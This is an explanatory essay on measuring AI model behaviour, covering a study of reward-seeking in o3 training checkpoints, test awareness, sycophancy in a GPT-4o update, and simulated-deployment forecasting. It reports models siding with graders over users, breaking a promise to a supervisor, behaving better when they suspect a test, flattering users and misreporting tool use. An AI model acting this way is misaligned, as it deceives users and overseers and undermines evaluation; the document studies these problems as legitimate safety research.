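Even a thorough check of every answer may not reveal why a model behaves well. The model might do what its developers intend, or it might do whatever it expects a grader to reward, and the answers will be the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes the two cases by changing what the model has learned about its grader.

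They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents state that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents swap the preferences. The researchers then give both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculate

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. In the second term, the preferences are reversed. The difference is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the other party, and zero if it ignores both. (For their averages, the researchers use log-odds instead of rates.) To validate the method, they trained models to please a known party, and it identified that party in most tests.

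Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents set users against the leadership instead, the results changed little during the run. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. But on two of the four main tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

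In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as holding opposite views on whether honesty or finishing the task matters more.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
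| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the researchers had tested only the copies whose documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late checkpoint would have looked more trustworthy than the early one. The other copies show how much the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader.

These checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, and the study concerns reinforcement learning for capabilities, not preference training. A reward model trained on human choices is also a grader, so a chatbot could learn to follow it in the same way, but Højmark and colleagues did not test that. The effect may not occur in all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a forum user called vigji tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3 before and after verifiable-reward training and did not find the effect.

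The variety of the training may be one reason for such differences. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

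As a simplified example, suppose a training run has 1,000 updates. With one training environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader wants can each be useful 1,000 times. With 100 environments, each local trick is useful about 10 times, while the general habit can still be useful 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. This is a problem for developers, because varied training is also the obvious remedy for good behaviour that holds only in familiar cases.

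Varied training can also have good effects. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness. The model improved in subjects left out of the training and became more robust when prompts gave it a hostile persona. This replicates an earlier OpenAI result, though the effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. The improvement is evidence against a narrow, memorised change, but it doesn't show whether the model acquired better traits or a better idea of what graders like, since either could raise its scores.

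### When a visible change is enough

Most requests to chatbots are ordinary, so a change that holds only for those can still prevent a lot of harm. When Qi and colleagues tested plainly worded harmful instructions, the Llama chat model gave harmful answers 0% of the time and the Gemma chat model 2.1%, far less often than their base models.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests, of which 950 are plain and 50 come from people trying to get round its refusals. A model without safety training answers 69% of them, giving 690 harmful answers. A model with shallow safety training refuses all the plain requests but answers 60% of the others, giving 30 harmful answers. In this invented example, harmful answers fall by 96%, although the model still answers most requests from people trying to get round its refusals.

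Writing harmful text less often is a real safety gain when the text itself causes the harm and that harm adds up across users. Examples include insults, encouragement of self-harm, and instructions for someone who would give up after one refusal. If the chatbot doesn't write the text, that harm doesn't occur, whatever happens inside the model.

The argument fails for faults that users can't see. If training makes false answers more convincing, it misleads people making ordinary requests. Similarly, a chatbot that no longer voices stereotypes may still mark down job applicants for writing in a dialect, and its polite language doesn't help them.

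It also fails where a single success could be catastrophic, as with serious help towards a weapon of mass destruction. The 30 remaining answers could then matter more than the 660 that training prevented, because they go to the most determined people. These people can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

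Good behaviour in ordinary conversation is not enough for agents that work for long periods without supervision. The late o3 checkpoint could look honest or dishonest depending on what it had learned about its grader, and a model may recognise when it is being tested. If an agent has access to money, code or private records, developers need to test what it does when nothing suggests it is being tested.

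## Checking that a finding holds for the deployed product

Most of the experiments so far tested a model's weights directly or through a developer's programming interface (API). Most people use a chatbot through an app, where the developer can change its behaviour without retraining the model. A before-and-after test of the app can therefore show an improvement that training didn't cause, or miss a fault that is still in the weights.

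### What a product adds to the model

A system prompt can hide a habit that came from training. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models used goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool, and added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress it. Someone who tested only Codex might think that training had removed the habit. Outsiders can rarely test a product both with and without such an instruction, but OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it.

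Filters can hide a fault in the same way. The GDELT Project's *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety* describes reporting biases to chatbot companies, which often fixed them within hours, sometimes by blocking a whole category of requests before they reached the model. Changing a few words often brought the same bias back, and later updates sometimes undid the fixes. The post shows that this happens but gives no figures on how often.

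Memory makes the same chatbot behave differently for different people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that information about the user can make a model more sycophantic, so a tester with a new account may see less sycophancy than someone who has used the product for a year.

Routing means sending different requests to different models under one product name. In September 2025, ChatGPT began to pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Suppose the default model answers 10% of such conversations badly and the reasoning model 2%. If the router catches 80% of them, the product's rate of bad answers becomes

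$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 3.6\%$$

This is a fall of 64%, although neither model has changed.

The model itself can also change while its name stays the same. In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. A test result for "GPT-4o" is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the test.

### The 2023 drift studies

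The best-known attempt to measure such changes from outside is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answers sensitive questions that it should decline | 21% | 5% |
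| Answers the same questions inside a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% |
| Gives an opinion on questions from public polls | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Writes code that runs exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Writes code that passes once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |

The first version of the paper drew attention because GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between the March and June versions, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. That test used only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, then tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The apparent drop in accuracy was therefore mostly a change in the model's default guess.

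Chen and colleagues later added their own composite numbers and got the figures of 84.0% and 51.1%. A model could roughly match the March score of 84.0% without real skill. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in their range are even or end in 5, so a model that spotted only those and called every other number prime would score about the same. The newsletter had left out numbers with such small factors, which may be why it found no skill.

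The code result has a similar explanation. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running as returned, but the code itself had improved. In both cases, as the newsletter argued, the model's behaviour had changed, but there was no good evidence that it had lost an ability.

The results on refusals are more reliable, because a refusal is itself the behaviour of interest. GPT-4 clearly became less willing to answer sensitive questions and to give opinions. GPT-3.5 answered more sensitive questions, rising from 2 to 8 out of 100, but that could be chance. Its opinions changed between versions on 27% of the poll questions, which is convincing because only 2.8% and 7.0% changed when Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice.

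None of this shows why GPT-4 changed. Chen and colleagues guess that OpenAI had deployed "a stronger safety layer", which could mean new training or a filter. They also tested dated versions through the API with the default system prompt, so they did not measure what ChatGPT's users saw. *ChatLog* (2023), which recorded ChatGPT's answers daily and monthly, set aside the question of causes. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse and thought the lack of release notes might matter more.

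### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the clearest case of a possible preference-training effect in a live product, because the company said what it had changed and then reversed it. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

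The update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory and better use of user feedback, which included the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Some invented numbers show how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.4 lower than a frank one, while users' ratings score it 0.6 higher. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer's advantage is

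$$0.6w - 0.4(1-w) = w - 0.4$$

Training discourages flattery as long as $w$ is below 0.4. Two new signals of this kind, each with a weight of 0.25, would together reward flattery, though neither would alone.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the offline tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. People seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

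The A/B test was a poor check because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward. If users like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test of whether users like the model.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from current and former staff. Four employees said that users preferred the new version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to HH, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the channel was separate from the formal review, but the staff's account makes the warning sound clearer.

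### How much the update proves

The new signal probably contributed to the flattery. Complaints began as soon as the update went out, and the flattery eased after OpenAI withdrew the update. The mechanism is also well understood, since Shapira and colleagues proved that optimising a reward that favours agreement makes a model agree more.

The system prompt, rather than training, might have caused the flattery. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. OpenAI says that replacing it reduced much of the harm, but this doesn't show that the old prompt caused the flattery, because a new prompt can also suppress a trained habit, as it did with the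 goblins. To separate the effects of the prompt from those of training, OpenAI would have had to run the old and new weights under both prompts and publish the four results.

Memory could also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback is therefore a comparison between two sycophantic versions, and OpenAI published no measurement of how much their sycophancy differed.

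OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the other changes in the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams that examined HH concluded that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. That conclusion is firmer than OpenAI's own, but the article describes no experiment that supports it.

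Something in the update probably increased sycophancy, and the ratings were plausibly an important part of the cause, but the evidence can't show how much of the increase came from them.

Retraining the model without the new signal from thumbs ratings would have come close to showing whether the ratings caused the increase in sycophancy. OpenAI would start from the same checkpoint, keep every other change, and test the result under the same prompt and memory settings. If sycophancy stayed at GG's level, the ratings were necessary for the increase. A second run with the ratings as the only change would show whether they were sufficient. They might not be if, as OpenAI says, the changes together caused the increase. Repeating each run several times would show how much the results vary by chance. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such a test.

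### A habit that OpenAI did trace

The goblin case shows what a developer can learn with access to its own training data. OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did.

The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, so the prompt alone could have explained the creature words. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without those words. It found that the reward for the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. During training, mentions of creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in those written with it, so the habit had spread beyond the only personality the reward applied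 to.

Product data alone would have been misleading twice. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, although this did not change the model's weights. Mentions increased again with GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and the model's SFT data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins.

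This is better evidence about a reward signal than anything OpenAI published on the GPT-4o update, because it includes the signal's scores. It is still weaker than a controlled retraining would be. For later training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words, so a drop in mentions of goblins would not show which change mattered more.

### Measuring behaviour in real conversations

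Developers can also measure a behaviour directly in users' conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* compared an updated GPT-5 with the August version, in real traffic and on a set of difficult test conversations. The last column is calculated from the test scores.

| Subject | Fall in undesired answers, real traffic | Answers that met OpenAI's standard on the tests | Fall in undesired answers, tests |
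|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 94% |

For two of the three subjects, the tests showed a larger improvement than real use did. This may be partly because OpenAI picks test conversations that are likely to produce bad answers. If it picks them because an earlier model failed on them, a new model has an advantage. For example, two models might each fail in 5% of ordinary conversations, but in different ones. The second would look much better on a test made up of the first model's failures, even though both fail equally often in ordinary use.

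The figures for real traffic also have problems. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages would add about 1,000 false alarms to those 100, and the measured improvement would then depend mostly on conversations that weren't emergencies. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases. The clinicians it had judge answers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

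OpenAI reports the reductions in bad answers as percentages without the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how many bad answers remain. Training may also not be the only cause. Besides post-training the model, the company had rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and expanded access to crisis hotlines. It attributes the reduction for suicide and self-harm to both the improved model and "additional safeguards". The figures are therefore good evidence that the product improved, but weaker evidence of the training's effect.

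### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI described a method that comes closer to separating the model from the rest of the product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. Because the users' messages stay the same, a change in behaviour can't come from people asking different things.

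OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations and forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. After each release, OpenAI ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts, which were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

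When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of the 13, which is close to chance. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

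To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from its real answers had to come from the test setup. The largest errors came mainly from that setup. Every before-and-after comparison would benefit from the same check, because a gap between a simulated model and a real product may be due more to the simulation than to the training.

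They also found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was deployed than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt during that time may be partly responsible. Someone comparing one week before a launch with one week after it could therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

The conversations exclude business accounts, API use, file attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The method simulates only one answer at a time, so it may miss faults that build up over a long exchange. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of one million.

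So far, OpenAI has used the method to compare finished models. It could also replay the same conversations through an SFT checkpoint and its preference-trained successor, with the same prompt and filters, to measure what preference training adds in ordinary use. Google DeepMind did part of this when it compared two versions of Gemini on real user prompts.

### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that models rarely identify them as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or an evaluation. They also used a monitor to search the model's written reasoning for mentions of graders or oversight.

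| Source of the conversations | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |

The first column measures whether the model can recognize a test when asked, but the model may not consider this while answering. The classifier also relied heavily on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The second column is more relevant because it records what the model considered without being asked.

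OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, including tests of its o3 model. This is a particular problem when comparing a model before and after training, because training can change this awareness as well as the behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about experiments on OpenAI's models, reports that some alignment training at least doubled test awareness. In a separate reinforcement learning run, test awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one.

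Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 2% of the time when it does. If it recognised 2% of tests as tests, a tester would measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If it recognised 20.6% of them, the measured rate would fall by about 15%, to 8.4%, even though users would still see the model misbehave 10% of the time. If it recognised every test, the measured rate would be 2%.

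How much a model's ability to recognise a test affects the results depends on the behaviour being measured. It matters little for factual errors, since rewording a false answer doesn't make it correct. But a model that has learned what graders reward may well flatter less or refuse more when it expects to be graded. Testers can check for this by making the same request in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use.

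### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can send the same prompts to a dated version of a model at intervals, run the prompts twice on each version to measure chance variation, and keep every answer. In the app, they can record the date and settings and turn memory off. This is enough to show that behaviour changed. They usually can't see the system prompt, which model answered, whether a filter affected the answer, or how the model behaved before preference training.

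Public conversations can partly replace private ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, taken from WildChat. For three recent models, the resulting misbehaviour rates were on average within a factor of about three of those in OpenAI's real traffic. In a related test by Williams and colleagues, predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would do better were correct 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

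That is useful for ranking common faults, but too imprecise to confirm that an update cut a fault by a third. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks as for other kinds. About two-thirds of the conversations have at most two user messages, so they are also a poor test of long conversations, where OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken.

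Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, ran the models with all the product's safeguards. An outsider who uses the API may not get the same safeguards or see the model's private reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader made the predictions somewhat worse on average, but it made predictions of whether a model had concealed its uncertainty much worse.

### What developers disclose

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with major models, contain scores that outsiders couldn't obtain themselves. Separate scores for each category can show changes that a single claim that a new model is "safer" would hide. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 shows that the "instant" version did better than GPT-5.1's on mental health (0.995 compared with 0.883) but worse on harassment (0.770 compared with 0.836).

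The scores are less useful for tracing causes because they compare finished models. OpenAI also takes the older model's score from that model's latest version, which may differ from the version it launched. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 system card that the tests are deliberately difficult and that their error rates don't represent average use.

Developers also publish cards mainly for big launches. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o was not a big launch, and OpenAI admits that its release notes gave too little detail about the changes. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

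The law requires some disclosure, but little of it would help isolate the effects of preference training. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to keep technical documentation for the authorities, including a description of the training process. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, focused mainly on catastrophic risks. A change of tone like GPT-4o's might not count as a substantial modification. Neither law requires developers to publish intermediate checkpoints or how they weight their reward signals.

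Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish forecasts of misbehaviour in their system cards and later report the actual rates. Readers could then judge how far to trust a developer's tests, even without access to its data. To show what preference training contributed, the developer would also have to forecast misbehaviour for the same product without that training.
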